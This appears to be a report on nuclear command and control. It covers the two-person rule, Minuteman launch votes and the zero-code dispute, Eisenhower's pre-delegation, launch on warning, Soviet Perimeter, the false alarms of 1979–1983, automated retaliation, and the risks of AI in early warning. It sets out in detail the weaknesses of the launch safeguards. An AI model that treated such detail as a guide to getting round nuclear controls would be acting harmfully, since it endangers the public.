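Requiring both officers to turn keys applies the *two-person rule*, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, written for a preserved launch centre in South Dakota, explains that the switches were 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both. The U.S. Air Force study of 1961 also called for a wall between the officers to prevent one from coercing the other. It expressed doubt that two people were enough for Minuteman, since an unauthorised launch could involve 50 missiles at once.

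In practice, the second officer may be asleep. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the door open to more scrutiny* reports that the rules let one officer nap if the centre's blast door is shut, and that crews at two bases broke this condition in the same year by leaving the door open. *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker* (Jean, 2025) describes a visit to a centre in Wyoming where only a thin curtain separated the resting officer from the one on watch. The two-person rule still prevents the officer on watch from launching alone, because one person cannot turn both keys.

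The crews are in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, because no vote exists until they act. They have to decide whether a launch order is genuine, which gives them more to do than Horowitz and Scharre's button-presser, but the Air Force does not ask them to judge whether the president had good grounds for giving it. An officer told Jean that they had trained to do their duty quickly, "without thinking about it". The Air Force also screens everyone who works with nuclear weapons. According to Wiese, the screening removes both people who might launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered.

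### Launch votes and the inhibit command

Several official accounts confirm that a launch needs two votes. A photo caption in *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*, by the Twentieth Air Force, which runs the missiles, refers to "two different launch votes". *Launching Missiles*, by the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, states that another launch centre or an airborne command post must agree.

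A squadron has five launch centres and 50 missiles, and each centre can send votes to the whole squadron. A launch needs two votes out of five, so the system resembles the committees that Sah and Stiglitz studied. If each crew independently carried out a valid order 90% of the time, at least two would do so 99.95% of the time. A rule that needed two particular crews would succeed only 81% of the time. Requiring two votes also makes an unauthorised launch less likely. If each crew had a one-in-a-thousand chance of attempting one in some period, the chance that at least one crew would try is about 1 in 200, but the chance that at least two would is about 1 in 100,000.

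These figures are illustrative, and the last one is probably too reassuring. The U.S. Air Force committee warned in 1961 against assuming that people in similar surroundings act independently, and observed that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers came in spurts.

There is less public evidence about what happens to a lone vote to launch. In the original design, described in the 1961 report, if a pair of officers sent a launch command through error, confusion or disloyalty, another centre could put the missiles on hold with an *inhibit* command. An enemy agent could have misused that command to block a legitimate launch, so a second launch command started the countdown regardless of the inhibit. The designers also let a single centre launch the squadron after a six-hour delay, in case an attack left only that centre working.

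That delay gives the other crews time to veto a launch that people have already ordered. The system does nothing until the crew casting the vote turns its keys, but once the delay is running, it acts unless another crew objects. The designers took six hours of silence as evidence that the other crews were probably dead.

The aircraft company Boeing and John Bower of RAND, a research organisation, proposed replacing this window with a check on whether the other crews were still there. A lone launch command would expire after about five minutes, so that the other crews' silence could never complete a launch. A surviving centre could then ask the others for their status. If none replied, the missiles would accept its commands alone, with no six-hour wait. The committee recommended a different design for the first missiles, partly because that design could be ready sooner. Like Boeing and Bower,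 the committee wanted missiles to return to normal automatically some time after an inhibited launch. It added that the logic must not let one officer block a launch permanently.

Blair describes a much shorter window in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, written after an equipment fault in October 2010. He says that missiles that receive an illicit command wait for about 30 minutes so that other crews can cancel it. The Air Force officers whom Wiese quotes confirm that a crew can try to inhibit a launch and that several centres together can override that attempt. They do not mention a timer, and one says flatly that a single crew cannot launch. The two accounts are compatible if working crews can be relied on to cancel a lone vote, but Blair is the only source here for the length of any delay in today's system and for the claim that a lone vote still starts one.

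The 2010 fault cut the launch centres in Wyoming off from 50 missiles for about 45 minutes. Blair argued that if someone had sent an illicit launch command just beforehand, the crews could not have objected in time. He called this a remote, worst-case scenario, and there is no sign that anyone attempted a launch. An Air Force spokesman told the American Forces Press Service that one launch centre had apparently been transmitting in the wrong time slot, and that security teams had gone to check the missiles. Blair's point about the design still holds, because a lost connection can allow a launch that goes ahead unless crews object, but not one that needs a second vote.

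Today's missiles also react when their own crews fall silent. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* explains that crews must answer a prompt every six hours with a stand-down message. If they don't answer within ten minutes, the missiles begin to accept commands from an airborne command post. The missiles still do not launch unless people outside the silent crew's centre send a valid code.

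### The dispute over eight zeros

The locks for nuclear weapons in Europe did not cover Minuteman missiles. In August 1963, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* postponed a decision on locking them until a feasibility report was ready. Minuteman crews operated an enabling switch before turning their keys, and the switch's panel had eight thumbwheels for a code. Blair has long maintained that the code was 00000000 until 1977 and that every crew knew it.

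The Air Force denied this in a document prepared for Congress, stating that such a code "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. It said that crews had to receive a code before they could launch, both in the 1970s and in later decades.

Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's manuals. According to the edition in force in June 1973, the thumbwheels would "under normal conditions" stand at eight zeros. That alone is not conclusive, since a combination lock can stand at zeros when it is not in use, but the launch checklist in the same manual had no step for entering a different code. Under the checklist, the crew only had to turn the switch. The March 1978 edition added a step for a crew member to insert an unlock code.

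Blair also quotes the 1977 official history of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that then ran the missiles. The command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, who would then be on duty more often and need to sleep during their shifts. Because one officer could be asleep, the command needed another protection against unauthorised launch. It therefore removed the enabling code from the launch centres and installed new panels that worked only with a code sent in the launch order. According to the history, the purpose was to end each centre's "independent launch capability".

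Blair's quotations and description are this report's only source for the Air Force's document, and he was a party to the dispute. Even so, the manuals and the command's history support him on the main point, that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to enable their missiles, whatever digits the panel showed. The panel, with its code set to zeros, did not lock them out. Setting the panel could not by itself launch a missile, because launch still required two officers in each crew and, normally, a second crew.

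The U.S. Air Force committee had anticipated the weakness in 1961. It wanted a separate enabling officer beside every silo, but guarding 600 silos around the clock would have doubled the missiles' operating cost over five years. It settled for a switch in the launch centre, and listed as a remaining problem that the enabling equipment would be in the same room as the launch officers. After 1977 the code came from outside that room, although the equipment was still inside.

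Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that teams change the Minuteman codes every year, and that the work at a missile site can take up to 20 hours.

### Forces without coded locks

During the Cold War, the United States did not fit coded locks to the missiles on its submarines. The crew had to receive and authenticate an order, and several officers had to act together, but they could physically launch without a code from ashore. Britain relied on procedure for longer. The Royal Air Force armed its last free-fall bombs with a key rather than a code until it retired them in 1998, and British missile submarines can still launch without a code from the government.

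Wiesner's four aims help explain the difference. A submarine at sea carries no allied crew and is very hard for outsiders to seize, so it needs a lock less than a bomb at an airfield in another country does. A lock could also do more harm on a submarine, which may lose contact with a government that an attack has destroyed. If the code was lost with the government, the crew could not launch the missiles. The remaining danger is unauthorised use by the crew. A navy without locks relies on discipline and on the number of people who would have to cooperate to prevent this.

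The US Navy later decided that procedure alone was not enough. Blair reports in Time that an investigation in the 1990s made the Navy worry that submarine crews might receive and carry out unauthorised orders, so it overhauled its system. By 2010, he wrote, no US strategic force would accept a launch order as valid without the proper unlock codes.

Other states have kept warheads and missiles in separate places, as China did for decades. Nobody can then launch a nuclear missile until people have brought the warhead, fitted it and prepared the missile. This process needs no secret code, involves many people and takes long enough for someone to notice a mistake. It also leaves the force exposed to a surprise attack, which is the danger that the "always" requirement is meant to cover. In 2016 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reported that the Chinese military had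 begun to argue for putting its nuclear weapons on alert for the first time and for building a system to warn of attack. The group feared that this would increase the risk of a mistaken launch, because new warning systems tend to produce more false alarms.

A state that relies on keeping warheads separate from their delivery systems also has to decide when to join them. Once troops have fitted the warheads during a crisis, only discipline prevents their use unless the weapons have locks. Arceneaux, writing about command systems more generally, argues that a state makes a crisis more dangerous if, early in the crisis, it gives subordinate commanders the means to launch.

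### Valid orders given in error

Coded locks, two-person crews and launch votes all test whether an order is authentic, not whether it is right. If a president believed a false warning and ordered a launch, the order would contain the correct codes, the missiles would unlock and the crews would have every reason to turn their keys.

The short time available makes such an error easier to make. Blair and Panofsky (2007) write that the crews who watch for incoming missiles have three minutes to reach a preliminary conclusion about whether an attack is real. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*, Blair said that a missile fired from a submarine could arrive in about 15 minutes and one from another continent in about 30. The president has to decide in the time that remains.

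In 2022 the US government committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on the policy, says that it was never meant to keep AI out of the wider command system. He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and wants the decision to use the weapons to stay with the president. On that reading, a person must still authorize their use, but may do so based on a machine's assessment, without time to check it.

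Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, argues that the United States should design its command system to guard against "ill-informed or unwise employment" as well as accidents. This aim is wider than Feaver's "never", which excludes only launches without a legitimate order. It could involve giving the president better information or more time, or requiring a second person's consent. Whether one leader should have sole authority to order a launch is a political question that locks cannot resolve.

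At present, once the president has given a mistaken but valid order, only the people who transmit it or carry it out could stop it. Blair told Princeton Alumni Weekly that treating their disobedience as the main safeguard was "not reassuring". The voting rule weakens that safeguard further because two votes are enough to launch the missiles. At least four of a squadron's five crews would have to refuse, and an airborne command post could still launch the missiles without them.

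## Automatic and delegated nuclear retaliation

A weapon that only the president can unlock is useless if the president dies in the first minutes of a war. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, describe how planners on both sides of the Cold War came to worry less about an attack on all their weapons than about one on their leaders, which would leave the forces without orders. Strategists call such an attack *decapitation*. It can work even if every leader survives, because the blast, radiation and electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions can disable the cables, radio links and satellites that carry orders. According to Blair (2014), secret US studies concluded that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders.

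The United States and the Soviet Union built deep bunkers, and the United States also kept a command post in the air, which made it more likely that someone with authority would survive an attack. Governments could also change how retaliation starts. A president can give commanders advance authority to launch (*pre-delegation*) or decide while the enemy's missiles are still in flight (*launch on warning*). Engineers can also build equipment that detects an attack and passes on the authority to launch, or even the launch order itself. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system worked this way, though witnesses disagree about how much it did without people.

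### Eisenhower's instructions

President Dwight Eisenhower began delegating nuclear authority in the mid-1950s, when he approved the use of nuclear weapons against aircraft attacking the United States. The National Security Archive describes this authority as "almost automatic" and contrasts it with the care presidents took to prevent impulsive use in other circumstances.

Eisenhower then approved wider instructions, which Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, reconstructs from the declassified papers. The president signed the authorisation on 22 May 1957, and officials revised the detailed text until May 1960. It covered the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command, among others. They could use nuclear weapons if there was no time to consult the president or no way to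 do so, and if the enemy had begun one of these attacks:

- a missile launch against the United States from a submarine
- a missile, bomber or strafing attack on a major US force
- a major assault on foreign territory that major US forces occupied
- a nuclear attack on the United States itself.

The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes a passage whose main condition is that "immediate communications have become impossible" between the president and defence officials.

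These conditions went beyond retaliation for a nuclear strike. Burr points out that, apart from the word "missiles", the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces abroad. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower saw some of the danger. In June 1958 he objected that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", although he accepted that a rapid response might require it. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen their copy. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the text the same way.

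Under pre-delegation each commander is a gate, because nothing happens until a commander gives an order. The president is no longer a gate and keeps only the anticipatory correction that Baum and Laux describe, which means setting limits beforehand. Any commander can act alone, so adding commanders works like adding approvers under Sah and Stiglitz's rule that one approval is enough. If each of seven commanders had a 50% chance of surviving an attack, the chance that at least one survived would be about 99%. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly concluding that the conditions were met, the chance that at least one did so would be about seven in a thousand. Both figures are illustrative and assume that the commanders' chances are independent, but their errors would not be independent if all seven received the same false report.

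The documents suggest that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued the arrangement. The Los Angeles Times cites unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed in 1998, when the first papers came out. The public learned of the instructions only in the early 1980s. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had feared that a leak would lead allies to restrict the weapons or expel US forces.

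### Launching on warning

Launch on warning keeps the decision with the president but leaves little time for it. According to Brown and Lewis, a land-based missile takes just under 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Launching the US land-based missiles takes two minutes and launching those on submarines takes twelve, so between 18 and 28 minutes remain for everything else. Warning crews have to identify the attack and commanders have to explain the options, which leaves the president "at most twelve minutes". Brown and Lewis take that figure from Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons.

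The president must still approve a launch under this arrangement, but has to decide from sensor data before any explosion confirms the attack. Most alarms will be false if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a surprise attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, and the warning system produces a false alarm serious enough to reach the president once a decade. Only about one such alarm in a hundred would be genuine. In the illustrative comparison of defaults above, launching without human approval was justified only if the probability of a real attack was above 99%, but a president who relied on the alarm alone would be launching at about 1%.

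Other evidence can raise or lower that probability. One safeguard is *dual phenomenology*, which means checking for an attack with two types of sensor, such as satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019), run by the physicist Pavel Podvig, argues that the Soviet Union could not rely on this check and had to design its command system accordingly.

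Former Soviet officials have given conflicting accounts of what they planned. For their Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet land-based missile force. He said the main aim was to launch as soon as the system detected an attack. Satellites would detect an enemy launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radars would confirm it about 14 minutes before. An order then took 13 seconds to reach every launch site from Moscow, so leaders could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire in time. The missile engineer Viktor Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the Soviet plan was to strike first, because informed officials doubted that their forces could survive an attack and respond.

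Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disagrees with both. In the late 1960s, a government commission considered launch on warning but chose to absorb an attack before retaliating. In the early 1980s, the military began moving towards launching during an attack, but only after nuclear explosions had confirmed it. Podvig accepts that the equipment made launch on warning possible but argues that it would have been extremely risky, because the Soviet Union had no radars close enough to American launch sites to give leaders more time. Korobushin's timings may therefore accurately describe what the system could do, but not what leaders would have done.

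Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. The 2024 version adds massive attacks by aircraft and other means. Podvig notes that the doctrine does not require the incoming weapons to be nuclear, but says the wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain.

In 2013 the US government told the Defense Department to look for ways to rely less on launching under attack while keeping the ability to do so. Brown and Lewis want the president to go further and require plans in which US forces hold their fire for days. They prefer this to some campaigners' proposal to make missiles physically slower to launch. In a crisis, two countries that had slowed their missiles might race to restore them to readiness, and each would have a reason to attack before the other finished.

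### Perimeter, step by step

Blair writes that the Soviet leadership rejected pre-delegation because it went against a political culture of centralised control. The leadership approved the development of Perimeter in 1974. According to Blair's *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart on 13 November 1984. The first carried a radio transmitter and relayed a launch order to the second, which then flew from its silo to a test range in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on duty in 1985.

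Podvig gives the fullest description of the procedure, drawing heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system:

1. In peacetime, the command system is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. When the General Staff receives and validates an alarm, its duty officer sets up a conference call. The participants probably have to include the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
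3. If they agree, they send a *preliminary command* from portable terminals, the Russian "nuclear suitcases". This connects the communication channels but launches nothing.
4. The preliminary command also allows at least one reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions hold. The post must confirm that nuclear explosions have taken place, and must establish that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central post.
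5. If the conditions hold, somebody at the reserve post assesses the situation and decides whether to issue the order.
6. Command missiles take off from hardened silos and broadcast the order directly to other missiles, bypassing the commanders and crews in between.

Podvig calls the command missiles in the last step "Perimeter", while many other writers use the name for the whole arrangement. The important disagreement is about the fifth step.

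In Blair's 1993 account, the General Staff activates a radio station near Moscow by sending it part of the code that unlocks the missiles. A small team there carries out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest is automatic. Equipment registers the loss of contact with the General Staff, detects nearby explosions, composes the launch order and sends it to the command missiles. Korobushin had gone further in 1992, saying that light, radioactivity and a rise in air pressure would trigger the system with "no need for anyone to push a button".

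Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his staff had designed this automatic trigger but that nobody ever built it. Two senior officials approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who became chief of the General Staff in 1984, rejected it on Korobushin's advice. If Surikov was right, Korobushin had advised against the device that he later described as working.

David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, also describes people making this decision. In an article about Yarynich, printed in West Hawaii Today (2012) after Yarynich's death, he writes that a handful of duty officers in a deep bunker might have had to decide whether to launch.

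| Account | What happens once leaders have switched the system on | Human role in the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, 1992 | Sensors trigger the command missiles | Neither gate nor veto |
| Surikov, 1993 | The same, but only on paper | Neither gate nor veto |
| Blair, 1993 | A small team performs mechanical steps and machines do the rest | Gate, if the steps are necessary, but with no decision to make |
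| Hoffman, 2012 | Duty officers decide | Gate |
| Podvig, 2025 | Someone in the chain of command assesses the situation and decides | Gate |

A Soviet document from 1985 is the best evidence against the fully automatic version. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) quotes Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official in charge of military industry, who complained that colleagues had neglected a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". He would hardly have written that if the system already existed. The document fits Surikov's account and was written at the time, while Korobushin and Surikov spoke years later. It does not show what the Soviet Union or Russia built afterwards. Blair's and Hoffman's accounts are less independent than they seem, because Yarynich gave key details to both.

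The system therefore probably could not retaliate unless the duty officers unlocked it, although nobody outside Russia knows how free they were to refuse. They would have had the leaders' permission, and no one to consult while explosions went off overhead. Still, they had more to judge than a Minuteman crew, which checks only that an order is authentic.

Even the automatic design had one form of human control after activation. The conditions for launch were not met while the General Staff stayed in contact, so living leaders could prevent a launch without pressing anything. Losing contact removed this last obstacle without anyone's consent. Lost contact alone is weak evidence of an attack, because a cable can fail in peacetime. By also requiring explosions, the designers made it far more likely that lost contact meant an attack.

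The United States had its own rocket-borne transmitters, the Emergency Rocket Communications System. The War Zone calls the two systems very similar and says the American one needed an active human decision before use.

Perimeter could deter an American attack on Moscow, but only if Americans knew about it, and Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping it secret was "utter stupidity". It could also reassure Soviet leaders, whether or not Americans knew about it. A leader who expects retaliation to follow even a successful decapitation strike has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

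### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and the US air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise designed to resemble a real attack had entered the live warning computer. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and within about six minutes concluded that the alarm was false. By then, fighter aircraft had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him.

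On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. The numbers changed in no plausible pattern, and different command posts saw different figures. The sensors had detected no missiles. Bomber crews started their engines while officers checked. Investigators later traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip. The computer constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the failing chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault caused another alarm three days later.

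Missiles from submarines could have arrived in about 15 minutes, so the officers had only a few minutes to decide whether the warning was real. In both 1979 and 1980, they could check the sensor reports separately from the computer that had combined them. Otherwise, they could only have judged whether the display made sense, which would have exposed the error in 1980 but perhaps not in 1979.

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors themselves. According to Podvig, the military had formally accepted the satellite system only nine months earlier. Its computer reported one missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, which it classified as a missile attack. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, and his crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators could see the picture from the satellite, and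 it showed no launch. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

Petrov said he had other reasons for doubt. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in that tense autumn, he believed the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and the new system was already known for errors. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. By Korobushin's timings, Petrov had about 16 minutes between the satellite's first signal and when radars should have detected any real missiles.

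Podvig considers the common claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war unlikely to be true, because alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly and there is no evidence that it was preparing to act on this one. Even if its leaders had believed the warning, the next step was the preliminary command, which would not have launched anything. They would then have waited for explosions, and there would have been none.

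Petrov was a monitor, on the loop for the warning and outside the loop for the decision to launch. The computer sent its alarm to the next headquarters automatically, and the alarm apparently went all the way to the General Staff without his approval. He could correct the machine's report by adding his own, but he had no launch to cancel, since nobody had ordered one. His report mattered because confirming the attack would have removed a good reason to doubt it. A launch required action by people further up, who could send the preliminary command and the launch order.

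Other Soviet incidents show how much people discounted signals from their equipment. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site ran a training program for a visiting party official without informing headquarters. The program simulated a Chinese missile attack, and the alarm went to every higher command post. An army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed. In the mid-1970s, a fault sent about 30 missile command posts an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. The others were right not to obey, but the same scepticism could have delayed the response to a genuine order.

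Podvig also doubts accounts of the best-known later case. In January 1995 a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Brown and Lewis report that aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the nuclear suitcase, and Yeltsin said he had used it. Podvig finds no disinterested witness to confirm this, and he finds some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the following day.

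None of these alarms included a nuclear explosion, so none would have met Perimeter's conditions. They are strong evidence against launching on warning and weaker evidence against automatic retaliation after a confirmed attack. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could trigger the automatic version, he replied that it was switched off except in a crisis. That leaves fewer days when an error could happen, but the system is still on during crises, when leaders are most likely to mistake an error for an attack.

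### The argument from credibility

Some strategists see the removal of human choice as an advantage. In 1960 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined a "Doomsday Machine" that would destroy all human life if its sensors detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States. Kahn thought such a machine would be frightening and convincing, but rejected it because nobody could control it and a single failure would kill everyone. That year, the economist Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance". A leader who cannot credibly threaten to start a suicidal war can still create a situation in which war might start.

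Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, apply this reasoning to a country that wants to coerce others rather than defend itself. The argument has five premises:

1. A threat works only if the other side thinks there is a real chance that the punishment will follow.
2. Against an opponent able to retaliate, carrying out a nuclear threat would be self-destructive, and the stigma against nuclear weapons adds to the cost.
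3. Opponents will therefore doubt a leader who keeps the final decision.
4. A machine programmed to launch when someone crosses a line will not reconsider.
5. The opponent knows about the machine, believes that it is switched on and can avoid triggering it.

Automation may work even on an opponent that thinks the threat is probably a bluff. Let *V* be the value of what the opponent would give up by complying, *L* the loss from a nuclear attack and *q* the probability of an attack if it refuses. Ignoring other losses, the opponent does better to comply when *qL* > *V*, or *q* > *V*/*L*. If the attack would be 50 times as bad as complying, a probability just above 2% is enough.

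Schwartz and Horowitz tested the effect on more than 100 members of the UK Parliament and more than 1,000 members of the British public. Each read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some participants, chosen at random, read that an automated system would launch as soon as Russian sensors detected an intervention. The others read that people controlled the launch as usual. All participants then said whether they found the threat credible and whether they would respect Russia's red line.

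Members of the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe an automated threat. The parliamentarians were nine points more likely to support backing down, but on average did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less certain of the risk and so more cautious. The nine-point difference could also be due to chance. If about 50 parliamentarians read each version, a simple comparison between the groups would have a standard error of up to ten points. The result for the public is more reliable, but it measures belief in a threat that the researchers had described as automated, whereas a real government would have to prove that its threat was automated.

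Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that it is hard to convince opponents that retaliation is automated. Leaders dislike giving up control, so opponents have reason to doubt that they have. A government could not show an enemy its software without revealing weaknesses, and it would gain from bluffing. Public declarations, intelligence and a reputation for honesty might help.

The case for automatic *retaliation* rests instead on doubt that a country's leaders will live to respond, since few attackers would count on survivors not to retaliate. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued on these grounds that the United States needs its own dead hand. An attacker who knew of one could not expect to avoid retaliation by killing the leadership. But a country can achieve the same effect with forces and command posts that can survive an attack. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which only about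 15% of mobile launchers were assumed to survive an attack, and these were assumed to be enough to destroy 80 targets in the United States. If that many weapons survive, automation adds little unless the attacker can also kill or cut off everyone able to order a launch.

The main reply to both arguments is the risk of accident. Schwartz and Horowitz, who oppose building such systems, cite the software that contributed to two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading helped erase hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes. Hackers could also trigger or disable a launch, and a system based on machine learning would be harder to understand than one based on fixed rules. The risk also depends on what triggers the system. Nuclear explosions are fairly clear evidence, but a system designed to detect a NATO intervention has to distinguish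 an attack from an exercise, a rescue or a stray aircraft, and a mistake would start a nuclear war over something its owner might have preferred to ignore.

The effect on *crisis stability*, meaning how little either side gains by striking first, depends on timing. Once an automatic system is running and the enemy knows it, the enemy has little reason to attempt a decapitation strike. Before then, an enemy that expects the system to be switched on has a reason to attack early. If both sides have such a system and one activates by mistake, the other will detect real explosions, and nobody can call off the exchange. Brown and Lewis quote Scott Sagan, who describes such systems as "tightly coupled", meaning that they react quickly and leave "little opportunity for improvisation once problems occur".

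### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control in some form. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. The statements cover different parts of the process.

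| Statement | What should stay human | Part covered |
|---|---|---|
| US, UK and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information and execution |
| US and China, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| US Congress, law for fiscal year 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution |
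| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Decision |
| Russia, report of 2026 | A "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not specified |
| US, report of May 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions", in all cases | Information and execution |

In its May 2026 report, submitted before a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Trump administration reaffirmed the Biden administration's 2022 policy. Pakistan has supported human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. China's joint statement with the United States came from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, who also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI more carefully. In a November 2025 white paper, China said that people must take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons systems must stay under human control. Russia accepts human control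 in principle but has opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them.

The Arms Control Association adds that the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations, and are not discussing how to put the principle into practice. It is also unclear whether anyone could verify such promises.

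### The decision and the information behind it

A promise to keep the launch decision human does not cover the satellites, software, analysts and briefings that determine what the president believes when making it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, treat these functions as separate subsystems for strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. A president with twelve minutes to decide cannot redo the work of these subsystems, and so has little basis for refusing a response that software recommends.

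The promise to keep a person in the loop for *informing* the decision is therefore wider, but its meaning is unclear. Under Baum and Laux's definition, it would mean that no warning could reach the president without a person's contribution. The Soviet alarm of 1983 would have failed this test, because it went to the General Staff automatically while Petrov was still checking it. A looser reading would require only that someone like Petrov be able to add a comment. Chris McGuire's account of the US policy, in which AI may do much of the work of early warning, fits either reading.

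AI could improve early warning. Software that recognises a rocket test, a reflection or a faulty sensor would prevent some false alarms, and faster analysis would leave leaders more of the few minutes they have to decide. But AI could also remove the checks that exposed earlier errors. In 1979 and 1980 officers compared the computer's display with separate sensor reports, and in 1983 Petrov's crew looked at the satellite picture. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and radar data and also writes the summary, the same mistake may appear in both readings, which would then seem to confirm each other. If each type of sensor wrongly indicates an attack once in 100 occasions, two independent types would do so together once in 10,000, but two that depend on the same faulty software might do so almost once in 100.

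Developers also have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train such a model on, so they would have to rely on simulations. The 1979 error began with a simulation that looked real. Petrov was sceptical in large part because his equipment had a poor record. Operators would have less reason to question a system that had been right for years, and automation bias usually arises under those conditions.

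The US military seems to be moving slowly so far on AI in nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that it is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack. The Pentagon has put more effort into AI for intelligence analysis and planning, and has used it for both in recent operations in Iran.

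## Reactors that shut themselves down

Nuclear reactors have the opposite default to the locked weapons described above. When a reactor's instruments detect a dangerous condition, it shuts down without anyone's approval. In the earlier illustrative figures, failing to shut down when necessary did 10,000 times as much harm as shutting down needlessly. Some faults also develop within seconds, faster than a person can reliably diagnose them.

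### How a trip works

A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms, which release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods absorb neutrons, so inserting them stops this chain reaction. The *control system* adjusts the reactor during normal running. A separate *reactor protection system* compares measurements with safety limits and, when they cross a limit, inserts the rods. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind, this happens in six steps:

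1. Four sensors measure the same quantity, such as the pressure of the cooling water. Each belongs to a separate channel with its own power supply and wiring.
2. Each channel compares its reading with a preset limit and signals for a trip if the reading crosses it.
3. A logic circuit orders a trip when at least two of the four channels signal.
4. The circuit cuts the current to a coil in a *trip breaker*, a large switch. Without current, the coil releases a spring that opens the breaker.
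5. The open breaker cuts power to the electromagnets that hold up the control rods.
6. The rods fall into the core under their own weight, usually within two or three seconds.

In boiling-water reactors the rods enter from below, so stored pressure pushes them up.

Losing power releases the rods, so a power cut has the same effect as a trip signal. Reactors usually have two breakers in series, each with its own logic circuit, and opening either one releases the rods.

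The voting in step 3 follows the formula that Sah and Stiglitz used for committees. The figures below assume that each channel misses 1% of real dangers and gives a false alarm on 1% of other occasions, and that the channels fail independently.

| Channels needed for a trip | Necessary trips missed | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only one | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 2% |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.01% |
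| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of four | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

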